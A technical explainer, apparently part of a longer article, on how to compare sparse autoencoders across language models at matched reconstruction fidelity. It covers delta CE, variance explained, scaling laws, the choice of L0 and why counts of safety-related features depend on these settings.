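$$\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-a} = 1 + \frac{\Delta L}{L-E} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(1+\frac{\Delta L}{L-E}\right)^{-1/a}$$

The share of its compute that a model retains depends on the rise in loss relative to $L - E$, the part of the loss that more compute could still remove. Suppose, for illustration, that $a = 0.15$ and that splicing gives a delta CE of 0.1 nats. A model with $L - E = 1.0$ retains $1.1^{-6.67}$, or 53 per cent of its compute. With the same delta CE, a stronger model with $L - E = 0.5$ retains only $1.2^{-6.67}$, or 30 per cent. To retain 53 per cent, the stronger model would need a delta CE of 0.05 nats.

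This also shows how the GPT-4 figures can both be right. With $a = 0.15$, retaining 10 per cent of compute corresponds to a 41 per cent rise in $L - E$, or 0.21 nats if $L - E$ is 0.5. If zero ablation raised the loss by 11.5 nats, 0.21 would be 1.8 per cent of that increase, leaving 98.2 per cent recovered. These inputs are invented to show the arithmetic, not measured on GPT-4.

The measure is fragile in practice because it depends on $a$ and $E$, which are equally uncertain. With $a = 0.05$ instead of 0.15, the first model would retain 15 per cent of its compute rather than 53. An error in $E$ matters more for stronger models, because their $L - E$ is smaller. Fitting the curve requires a series of smaller models with the same design and training data, evaluated on the same text, and outsiders rarely have these. The curve describes pretraining, so it doesn't directly apply to a model later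 tuned for chat.

Raw delta CE is also hard to compare across models that divide text into tokens differently, because it is measured per token. A model whose tokens cover more text has more to predict at each step, so researchers comparing models from different families should convert delta CE to a per-character or per-byte value.

### Variance and loss often disagree

Delisle and Tan measured delta CE for nine of the models in their study, with the standard SAE and with PC1 bypassed:

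| Model | Intact loss | Delta CE, standard | Delta CE, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.213 |

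Gemma-2-9B's SAE has the worst total FVU of the nine but the smallest delta CE, while Qwen's has the best total FVU but ranks sixth on delta CE. Content FVU is little better at predicting the order, since Pythia-70M's SAE has the best content FVU but the second-largest delta CE. Across the nine models, the rank correlation with delta CE is −0.08 for total FVU and 0.15 for content FVU, and neither is distinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

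The two kinds of measure agree better within a single model. Bypass reduced delta CE by 44 per cent in Qwen, where it had also improved content FVU most, and by no more than 11 per cent in the other models. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed L0 and varied only the SAE's width, squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both KL and delta CE. However, the relationship varied with the type of SAE, and TopK SAEs gave a lower prediction loss than other designs at the same squared error. The relationship also did not always hold when the number of active latents changed after training.

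Mendoza-Smith's results include an extreme case in which two types of SAE had similar reconstruction errors but recovered very different proportions of the loss. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, one type had an error of 37 per cent of the original activation's length and recovered 94 per cent of the loss. At layer 5, the other had an error of 37.5 per cent and a loss recovered of −35 per cent.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

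One reason for the disagreement is that an error's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) revisits an experiment in which Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions did about 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as the random points, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so errors building up across the passage could not explain it.

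Random points may be too lenient a comparison for this result to show a defect in SAEs, as it first seemed to. A random step in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream moves a little in every dimension, including many that later layers hardly use, whereas an SAE that leaves out a real feature makes an error in a direction that the model does use.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried two more realistic steps of the same length. One was the difference between two activations from other tokens, and the other was the difference between two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Neither step used the original activation, because they found that subtracting it, as an earlier baseline had done, was damaging in itself. Most of the gap disappeared with these baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors did roughly as much damage as the artificial differences, although the comparison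 varied considerably between layers.

So SAE errors no longer look anomalous, at least in the middle layers of GPT-2. They still increase prediction loss as much as Gurnee measured, and the same squared error can increase it several times more in one direction than in another.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to steps towards activations it had produced itself than to random steps. Real activations sit on a plateau, where small changes barely affect the output. Synthetic activations built from SAE latents had no such plateau, which suggests that a sum of plausible latents lacks something the model relies on.

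SAEs trained end to end, with KL as the training objective instead of squared error, generally have large squared errors and low KL, so they would look poor in a comparison matched on FVE and good in one matched on KL. When Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along the error directions of these SAEs, KL stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

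### Lower variance explained, better predictions

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, found the same kind of reversal without training on the model's output. Much of a layer's activation is carried forward from earlier layers. They predict each chosen layer's activation from that of the previous chosen layer, using a linear map plus an offset, and train the SAE only on the difference between the actual and predicted activations. They then add the prediction back to reconstruct the full activation.

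The researchers tested this on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents per layer and between 40 and 320 active. The new SAEs explained 78.0 to 86.4 per cent of the variance, less than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (82.3 to 90.2 per cent). But when they replaced all four layers and gave each SAE a clean activation from the intact model, the new SAEs had lower prediction loss than the ordinary ones at every level. With 320 active latents, the new SAEs' loss was 2.398 nats, against 2.260 for the intact model.

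The results were less consistent when each SAE received the output of the earlier replacements, as normally happens when several layers are spliced. Ordinary SAEs then did better with few active latents, while the new ones did better with 160 and 320. In Gemma-2-9B with 160 active latents, the new SAEs roughly halved delta CE, from 1.59–2.37 nats to 0.74–1.09, depending on the spacing of the layers.

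Poduval and colleagues conclude that their SAEs devote less capacity to inherited information and more to what the next layers use. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from an advantage that the stated sparsity doesn't show. The reconstruction at the last layer builds on the reconstructions at all the earlier ones, so it can use active latents from four layers, while an ordinary SAE can use only its own.

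Variance explained also seems to be a weak guide to the effects of manipulating several features at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B. On three language tasks, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) correlated only −0.11 to 0.03 with two measures of error in predicting the combined effects.

### When the spliced model predicts better than the original

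Delta CE can be negative. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE across layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, their method uses gradients to find the layer whose activation matters most to the prediction, and splices in a reconstruction only at that layer. With 64 active latents, delta CE was −0.20 nats and loss recovered was 103 per cent. An ordinary TopK SAE had a delta CE of +0.10 nats.

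By the other measures, the new SAE was less faithful than the other SAE. Its normalized squared error was 0.24, against 0.13, and its KL was about four and a half times as high. In a comparison matched on delta CE, it would therefore have scored better than a perfect reconstruction, even though it changed the model's predictions much more than the other SAE did.

The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which could give it an unfair advantage. Zeng and colleagues tested this by using the model's own top prediction instead, and delta CE was still −0.21. They attribute this to the SAE dropping parts of the activation that interfere with prediction. They split the unexplained residual into components parallel and perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction. Adding the perpendicular component back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33 nats, while adding the parallel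 one lowered it by 0.11.

They then retrained only the decoder, adding a penalty on KL to bring the spliced model's output closer to the original's. KL fell to a fifth of its earlier value and delta CE rose to +0.07, so the improvement in loss disappeared once the SAE was trained to preserve the model's behaviour.

On text that follows the model's own probabilities, expected delta CE equals KL, so it cannot be negative. A negative value requires text that the model predicts imperfectly. Zeng and colleagues tested a small instruction-tuned model on ordinary web text, where the intact model's loss was high, at about 4 nats, so there was probably plenty of room for a change to lower it by chance.

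### Lowering the loss without changing the SAE

Delta CE depends on both the SAE and the layers after it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) showed this in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the SAE fixed and adjusting the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each of the model's weight matrices and trains only those thinner matrices. The training minimised the KL divergence between the model with the SAE spliced in and the original model.

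In experiments with SAEs from Gemma Scope and 15 million tokens of training text, adapting only the layers after the SAE closed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss gap, leaving a delta CE of between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The SAE received the same activations and returned the same reconstructions, so its FVE, its L0 and any count of its features stayed the same while delta CE fell. In one test, adapting just the next layer achieved 88 per cent of the reduction.

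The loss improved on average but got worse on 37 per cent of tokens. General ability recovered only partly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0 per cent intact, 64.2 with the SAE spliced in and 65.7 after adaptation.

The gains were much larger with several SAEs in place at once. Splicing seven into Llama-3.1-8B gave a loss of 7.83 nats, which adaptation cut to 2.78. The dictionaries were the same in both cases, so most of the 7.83 nats came from later layers being unable to use the reconstructions.

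Even without adaptation, models may differ in how well their later layers tolerate reconstruction errors. The SAE of a more tolerant model can reach the agreed delta CE with a less complete dictionary, and its feature count will be lower for that reason alone.

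## Carrying out a matched comparison

Comparing two models at equal fidelity takes a range of SAEs for each, because nobody knows in advance which settings will reach the agreed score. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a layer in each model at the same relative depth. Set aside held-out text, including some of the kind the target features should respond to.
2. Train SAEs on each model over a grid of widths and L0 values, with several random seeds.
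3. Measure the fidelity of every SAE on the held-out text, with the same formula and the same token exclusions throughout.
4. Set a target score, fit a smooth curve through each model's results, and read off the settings at which that model reaches the target.
5. Train new SAEs at those settings, again with several seeds, and check that they do reach it.
6. Drop the dead latents, label the live ones by a single rule, and count the labels. Report the spread between seeds as well as the average.
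7. Repeat with a slightly higher and a slightly lower target, to see whether the same model stays ahead.

Step 5 is easy to forget. Interpolation gives only a width and an L0, and there are no latents to count until someone trains an SAE with those values.

He and colleagues trained a small grid of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 values of 80 and 160, and scored the SAEs on held-out text. Two widths and two L0 values are too few to show the shape of a curve. Fidelity also need not rise smoothly with width. For SAEs trained on attention-layer output, the wider dictionary recovered the model's performance less consistently than the narrower one at the same L0, so interpolating between them would be risky.

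A 2026 research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, carries out the interpolation for two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. It uses six L0 values from 8 to 256 to estimate how many active latents each model needs to keep the spliced loss within 10 per cent of the intact loss. In the middle layers, the smaller model needed 117 and the larger needed 188. Each setting had only one seed, so the uncertainty is unknown.

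The log uses linear interpolation. The forum post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* instead recommends fitting a Hill curve, a function from biology. The curve describes the rise in loss as a fraction of the rise under mean ablation, which starts near zero and levels off at one as the SAE becomes extremely sparse. The simplest version has one free parameter, so four SAEs are enough to fit it. The post leaves open whether these curves can be compared between models of very different sizes.

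The choice of layer can also affect the result. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for the latents that best predict whether a model will give a harmful answer. For English prompts, the signal peaked at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 40 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. A count taken 60 per cent of the way through each model would be close to the peak in Llama but far from it in Gemma, so a comparison should cover several depths.

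### What must be the same besides fidelity

Two SAEs can reach the same score with very different numbers of latents if researchers trained them differently. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, showed this on a single layer of GPT-2. Unlike a standard SAE, an end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's output: its training loss is the KL divergence between the spliced model's predictions and the intact model's, plus a sparsity penalty. A third version also penalises errors in the activations of later layers. All three began with 46,080 latents, and Braun and colleagues picked one SAE of each type with a similar delta CE:

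| Training objective | L0 | Live latents | Delta CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence plus later-layer error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third SAE has the lowest delta CE of the three and 42 per cent fewer live latents than the standard one. Braun and colleagues argue that standard training uses latents for patterns that hardly affect the model's predictions. The standard SAE's latents also point in more similar directions, a likely sign of feature splitting.

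End-to-end training is therefore attractive for a comparison matched on prediction loss, but training on KL divergence alone has serious drawbacks. Different seeds produced quite different latents, and later-layer activations differed greatly from the originals, so the model may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Penalising later-layer errors largely fixed both problems. Training took two to three and a half times as long as for a standard SAE.

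The architecture has to match too, since the SAE that Zeng and colleagues designed had a very different delta CE from a TopK SAE with the same L0 on the same model. The learning rate also matters, because Braun and colleagues could reduce the number of live latents in any of their three SAE types by raising it, with little effect on the trade-off between L0 and delta CE.

Training length can reverse a comparison between models. In the two Pythia models, after 10 million training tokens, SAEs with 32 active latents raised the loss by 27 per cent in the smaller model and 29 per cent in the larger. After 100 million tokens, they raised it by 10 per cent in the smaller model and 8 per cent in the larger. The share of live latents in the larger model's SAE also rose from 50 to 94 per cent, so there were nearly twice as many to count. Training every SAE on the same number of tokens doesn't solve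 this, because wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number needed on GPT-4 grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE twelve times as wide needs about five times as many tokens.

Researchers also have to agree on when a latent is dead. Braun and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 500,000 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 10 million. A latent that fires once in two million tokens would probably be dead by the shorter test and live by the longer one. Latents for rare dangerous topics are the most likely to be classified differently by the two tests.

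The labelling rule can matter more than any of these. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two rules to identify safety features in one public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 131,072 latents. The first rule selected every latent that fired on a larger share of harmful prompts than of ordinary instructions, which gave 54,390. Under the second, a language model read a short description of each latent and judged whether it was related to safety, which gave 11,470. The paper acknowledges that the first rule is very loose. By its annotation, ten of the 50 highest-scoring latents were generic, including one for pedicures and other beauty treatments. The first rule's count also depends on the prompts, and a different prompt collection gave 30,861.

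The held-out text should include safety-related material, as the same paper shows. Li, Yu and colleagues continued training the SAE on a mixture of half safety text and half general text. Variance explained rose from 73.0 to 84.3 per cent on safety text but only from 75.6 to 76.0 per cent on general text, so the SAEs before and after this training would count as equally good if matched on general text alone. After the training, the looser rule gave 58,729 safety features, 8 per cent more than before.

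### Raising L0 and raising width give different counts

Even when all of this is the same, autoencoders of different widths can meet the same fidelity target. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, six latents with two active at a time describe every shape as well as nine with one active at a time.

An SAE with more latents active at once (a higher L0) can describe a language model's activations by combining general latents. A wider dictionary with the same L0 has to put more of the description into each latent, so its latents tend to be more specific.

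Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off on GPT-4. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes until the error stopped improving and fitted one formula to the results:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the width, $k$ is the number of active latents, and $L$ is the FVU, measured after scaling each activation to length one. The other symbols are constants, with these fitted values:

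| $\alpha$ | $\beta_k$ | $\beta_n$ | $\gamma$ | $\zeta$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.26 | −0.017 | −0.042 | −1.32 | −0.085 |

For any fixed $k$ the formula reduces to a power law in width plus a constant:

$$L = A\,n^{-a} + B$$

$$A = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k}, \qquad a = -(\beta_n + \gamma \ln k), \qquad B = e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

$B$ is the fidelity floor, the error that the formula predicts will remain however wide the dictionary becomes. Solving for the width needed to reach a target gives

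$$n = \left(\frac{A}{L-B}\right)^{1/a}$$

With 32 active latents, $A = 1.4935$, $a = 0.1626$ and $B = 0.1990$. To reach an FVU of 0.35, the SAE needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.4935}{0.1510}\right)^{1/0.1626} \approx 1.3 \text{ million latents}$$

and to reach 0.30 it needs about 16 million. No width would bring it below 0.199. The same calculation for larger $k$ gives much narrower dictionaries:

| Active latents, $k$ | Fidelity floor | Width for FVU 0.35 | Width for FVU 0.30 |
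|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.199 | 1.3 million | 16 million |
| 64 | 0.188 | 270,000 | 1.9 million |
| 128 | 0.177 | 89,000 | 410,000 |

The three SAEs in the FVU 0.35 column have the same fidelity on the same model, but the widest has 15 times as many latents as the narrowest. If one latent in a thousand were labeled as deception-related in each SAE, the counts would be about 1,300, 270 and 89. A matched comparison therefore has to fix L0 as well as fidelity, or state some other rule for choosing among the SAEs.

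The formula applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. It also describes only one layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Other models need their own fits, and larger models generally need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

### A small error in fidelity becomes a large error in width

The two targets in the $k = 32$ row differ by five percentage points of FVU, but the widths differ by a factor of twelve. A five-point error in one model's score would therefore make its dictionary twelve times too wide or too narrow.

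The cause is the small exponent. For small changes,

$$\frac{\Delta n}{n} \approx -\frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{\Delta L}{L-B}$$

Since $1/a$ is about 6, a 1 per cent change in the distance to the floor changes the required width by about 6 per cent. At an FVU of 0.30 that distance is 0.101, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in FVU changes the width by about 6 per cent. An error of two points changes it threefold, which could make one of two identical models appear to have three times as many deception features as the other.

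Errors of this size are quite possible. In the tests described earlier, Delisle and Tan moved one SAE's total FVU by more than nine points by changing only the length of the text excerpts. Gao and colleagues also rounded their published constants, and depending on the digits they dropped, the 16 million figure could be anywhere from about 10 million to 25 million.

The count would change twelvefold only if the same share of latents received the label at both widths. The change could well be smaller, because wide dictionaries often have more dead latents and the added latents may concern other topics. Researchers can't know in advance how the share will change, so they should plot the count against fidelity for each model instead of reporting it at a single target. If one model has the higher count across the whole range, that result doesn't depend on the exact fidelity at which the models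 are matched.

### Choosing L0

The simplest rule is to use the same L0 in every model and vary only the width, but the chosen L0 may be wrong for some or all of the models. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with too few active latents learns the wrong features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations built from known features. One experiment used five features, with two active on average, and one of the five tended to occur with each of the others. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the feature that tended to occur with them. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one took on a negative component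 of the other. In a language model, for example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

An SAE can lower its squared error by mixing features in this way. In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73. An SAE with exactly the right features, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers who chose between the two by fidelity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

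Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test for finding a suitable L0 when the true features are unknown. Most latents should be irrelevant to any given activation, so their directions should have almost no overlap with it. If latents mix parts of many features, the overlaps grow. The test ranks all the overlaps in a batch and takes the value at a rank well beyond any plausible L0. In the artificial data, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point were also best at identifying known concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have a lower L0 than this, below 100.

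A higher L0 can improve reconstruction but also make rare latents less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, varied width and L0 separately in GPT-2, with three seeds for each combination. They paraphrased text on which a latent was active and checked whether it was still active. For rare latents, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5 per cent with $k = 32$ to 49.7 per cent with $k = 128$, although reconstruction improved as $k$ rose. Quadrupling the width changed the share by less than two percentage points.

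Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the TopK cutoff. With a large $k$, many active latents barely make the top $k$, and a small change of wording pushes them out. This matters for safety features, which are often rare, and especially for rules that count the latents active on a particular set of prompts. The latents that Huang and colleagues called "rare" fired on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of activations, and they excluded less frequent ones from the averages, so the effect on a rarer latent, such as one for bioweapons, is unknown.

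These results don't necessarily conflict. Mixed latents and latents that disappear under paraphrase are different faults, and an L0 of 128 may be high for GPT-2 but low for a model with a larger residual stream. Gao and colleagues also saw a trade-off in GPT-2, where raising L0 made individual latents harder to explain by simple word patterns but better at identifying known concepts, until L0 came close to the size of the residual stream.

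The most defensible approach is probably to run the overlap test on each model, choose an L0 near that model's turning point, and adjust the SAE's width to reach the target fidelity. If the turning points differ, researchers should also repeat the count with a common L0. If the models' ranking changes between the two counts, that is evidence about the SAEs' settings more than about the models.

### Description length as an alternative budget

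Another way to choose among SAEs of equal fidelity is to ask which gives the shortest description of the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once. Then, for each active latent, the sender has to specify which one it is and how strongly it fires. If the strength takes $b$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

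$$L_0\,(b + \log_2 n)$$

A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token, uses 1,405 bits per token if the strength of each active latent is stored in 7 bits. Sending the 768 raw activation values at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

The selection method can be used in a matched comparison. Researchers set a tolerance for reconstruction error or prediction loss, train several SAEs that meet it, round the activation strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and keep the SAE with the shortest total description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. At the same reconstruction error, wide, sparse SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, and narrow ones had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description length was in between, with latents for pen strokes.

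Minimising description length can also discourage needless feature splitting, which a sparsity penalty always rewards. For example, if two features each occur 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, separate latents for them give an L0 of 0.20 and a description length of 0.938 bits, ignoring their strengths. Adding a third latent for the cases where both occur lowers L0 to 0.19 but increases the description length to 0.954 bits, so splitting isn't worthwhile. If the features instead occur together 9 per cent of the time, the third latent reduces the description length to 0.598 bits, and the combination is arguably a feature of its own.

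It is less clear that this would limit the width of a language model's SAE. Applying the rough formula with $b = 7$ to the three GPT-4 SAEs with an FVU of 0.35 gives about 870 bits for $k = 32$, 1,600 for $k = 64$ and 3,000 for $k = 128$. The SAE with the widest dictionary needs the fewest bits, and $k = 16$ with 14 million latents would need fewer still. The formula gives only an upper bound, and it leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues treat as negligible over a large dataset. Using the latents' actual firing rates could change the order, but nobody appears to have tried this on a large model.

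### Published comparisons of safety features

A limited search found no published count of safety features across language models at matched fidelity. Li, Wu and colleagues used the same width and L0 in all three models for the toxicity counts described at the start, but did not match fidelity.

The closest recent study is Upadhyaya and Sikdar's, which compares safety-related latents in Llama, Qwen and Gemma across eight languages. Their SAEs had 32,768 latents for Llama, 114,688 for Qwen and 16,384 for Gemma. On held-out text similar to the training data, the Llama SAEs explained 77.6 per cent of the variance on average and the Qwen SAEs 86.8 per cent. Upadhyaya and Sikdar do not give corresponding figures for Gemma, whose SAEs came from Google's public collection. They wanted to know where safety-related latents are located and how they overlap with latents for particular languages, so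 they took the five highest-scoring latents of each kind at every layer. This choice made the number of safety features the same in every model.

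## Why the same fidelity is harder to reach in some models

The difficulty of reconstructing a model's activations depends partly on how their variance is spread across directions. Take two models whose activations have 1,000 dimensions each, and rank each model's principal components by variance. In Model A the variance of component $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, and in Model B it is proportional to $1/i$. The first $m$ components then explain a share

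$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} i^{-s}}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} i^{-s}}$$

of the variance, with $s = 2$ for A and $s = 1$ for B. To explain 90 per cent, A needs 6 components and B needs 473. To explain 99 per cent, A needs 57 and B needs 928.

This example illustrates the difficulty, but it is not a result about SAEs. Principal component analysis uses the same directions for every token, while an SAE uses a different handful for each. Suppose a third model has 1,000 perpendicular features, each present at the same strength on a random 1 per cent of tokens. All 1,000 directions have equal variance, so explaining 90 per cent of the variance takes 900 principal components. But an SAE with 1,000 latents could reconstruct every activation exactly, using about ten of them per token. A slowly falling spectrum is therefore a problem for an SAE only if the activations lack this kind of sparse structure.

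### Larger models need wider dictionaries

The clearest evidence that some models' activations are harder to reconstruct comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They took activations from the same relative depth in each model and allowed 32 active latents. Larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as width increased.

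The slower improvement complicates a matched comparison because the ratio between the widths the two models need grows as the fidelity target gets stricter. If the error falls as $n^{-a}$, halving it takes $2^{1/a}$ times as many latents. With illustrative exponents of 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one, the small model needs 32 times as many and the large one about 100 times as many. A fixed rule, such as giving the larger model four times the width, therefore can't match fidelity at every level.

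Gao and colleagues expected GPT-4 to need a very large dictionary because its broad capabilities should require many features. This could explain the trend with model size, but there are at least two other plausible explanations. One is that a larger model may use more features at once on each token, so a limit of 32 active latents would restrict it more than a small model. Under the scaling law for GPT-4, allowing more active latents greatly reduced the width needed, so repeating the size comparison at several values of $k$ would help test this explanation.

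The other possibility, suggested by Gao and colleagues, is that part of the activations is noise, with no structure for an SAE to find. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Geometric Wall*. SAEs trained on 768-dimensional random noise had a width exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of the same size. Doubling the width would therefore remove about 3 per cent of the error on noise and 16 per cent on GPT-2. A model with noisier activations could need a much wider SAE to reach the same fidelity, even if it contained no more features.

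### Released SAEs can suggest the opposite

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, compared public SAEs for three models and found that reconstruction error was lower for the larger ones. The SAEs differed in several other ways, though:

| Model | Layer | SAE width | Stated activation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 5 (the last) | 32,768 | 0.00026% |
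| GPT-2 small | 11 (the last) | 32,768 | 0.0039% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19 of 26 | 65,536 | 0.03% |

The larger the model, the less sparse its SAE. Sun, Wu and colleagues attribute the trend in error to this difference. The exact activation frequencies are doubtful. Multiplying them by the SAE widths gives averages of 0.09, 1.3 and 20 active latents per token, and an SAE with fewer than one active latent per token could hardly reconstruct anything. But if their ordering is right, the test was easier for the largest model because its SAE was the least sparse.

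Under the scaling law for GPT-4, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 at a width of 32,768 lowers FVU from 0.47 to 0.39. If these two SAEs belonged to different models, the model whose SAE had 128 active latents would look easier to reconstruct only because of that setting.

The comparison also used squared error without dividing by the variance, so its results partly reflect the size of each model's activations. The test text consisted of words and short sentences about topics such as weekdays and chemical elements, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary prose. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, recommends training SAEs at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. This advice is meant for comparing SAE designs, but it applies equally to comparing models.

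Another comparison shows how a few tokens can affect one model far more than others. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports explained variance at every layer of five models, calculated from squared norms without subtracting the mean. It was lowest in Llama-3-8B and in the second half of Qwen3-8B, but stayed above 0.7 everywhere. The calculation left out tokens whose squared norm was more than 20 times the median, which made up less than 1 per cent of all tokens. Including them would have changed explained variance by less than 0.03 in every model except Qwen3-8B, where they accounted for most of the error.

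A model can also seem harder to reconstruct than another because its SAE was trained on broader text or tested on more complex passages. The SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which specialise in a single domain, explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs for the same two Gemma models, at every L0 tested. The SAE in *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) uses more active latents on passages it predicts to be complex and fewer on simple ones. This gave lower reconstruction error than a fixed number of active latents, which suggests that complex passages benefit more from the extra latents.

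### Curved activations and The Geometric Wall

Even with one model and one SAE recipe, some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zaher and colleagues tried to explain this by the shape of the activations. Activations lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, much as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. A rolled-up sheet is harder to describe with straight lines than a flat one.

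Zaher and colleagues measured two main properties of this surface, its intrinsic dimension and its curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the surface. They estimated it by comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat patch. They estimated it by measuring the share of variation among an activation's 30 nearest neighbours that lay outside the best flat patch, then repeating this with 200 neighbours. The share stays about the same if the surface is flat and grows if it is curved.

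They then analysed all 844 of the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, which cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). For each layer they fitted a power law to the reconstruction error and calculated the width exponent at an L0 of 50. A larger exponent means that widening the dictionary reduces the error more. Finally, they tested whether the geometry of a layer predicted its exponent, using separate text to measure the geometry and the error.

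In the 9B model, curvature alone predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.87, where 1 is perfect prediction, and intrinsic dimension alone reached 0.74. Adding more measures did not help, because they overlap heavily. The relationship was stronger in the 2B model. In both models, more curved layers gained less from extra width.

Curvature changes gradually through a network, so it might predict the exponents only because it tracks depth. To test this, Zaher and colleagues left out blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layers next to each block. A model using intrinsic dimension and curvature still predicted the missing exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.83 in one network and 0.96 in the other, better than any formula based on depth alone.

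The fitted exponents may be too low, however, because the main analysis assumed that there was no fidelity floor. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate one. At three layers of the 2B model that had more widths, fits without a floor gave exponents that fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, while fits with a floor gave exponents between 0.38 and 0.40. Curvature therefore seems to raise the floor more than it slows progress towards it.

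Because intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two independently. The surfaces had between 4 and 16 intrinsic dimensions and sat in a space of 128. The researchers trained SAEs with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096 on each. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the two properties had quite different effects:

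| What the geometry predicts | $R^2$, intrinsic dimension | $R^2$, curvature | $R^2$, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error left at the largest width | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The SAEs reconstructed the 13 completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

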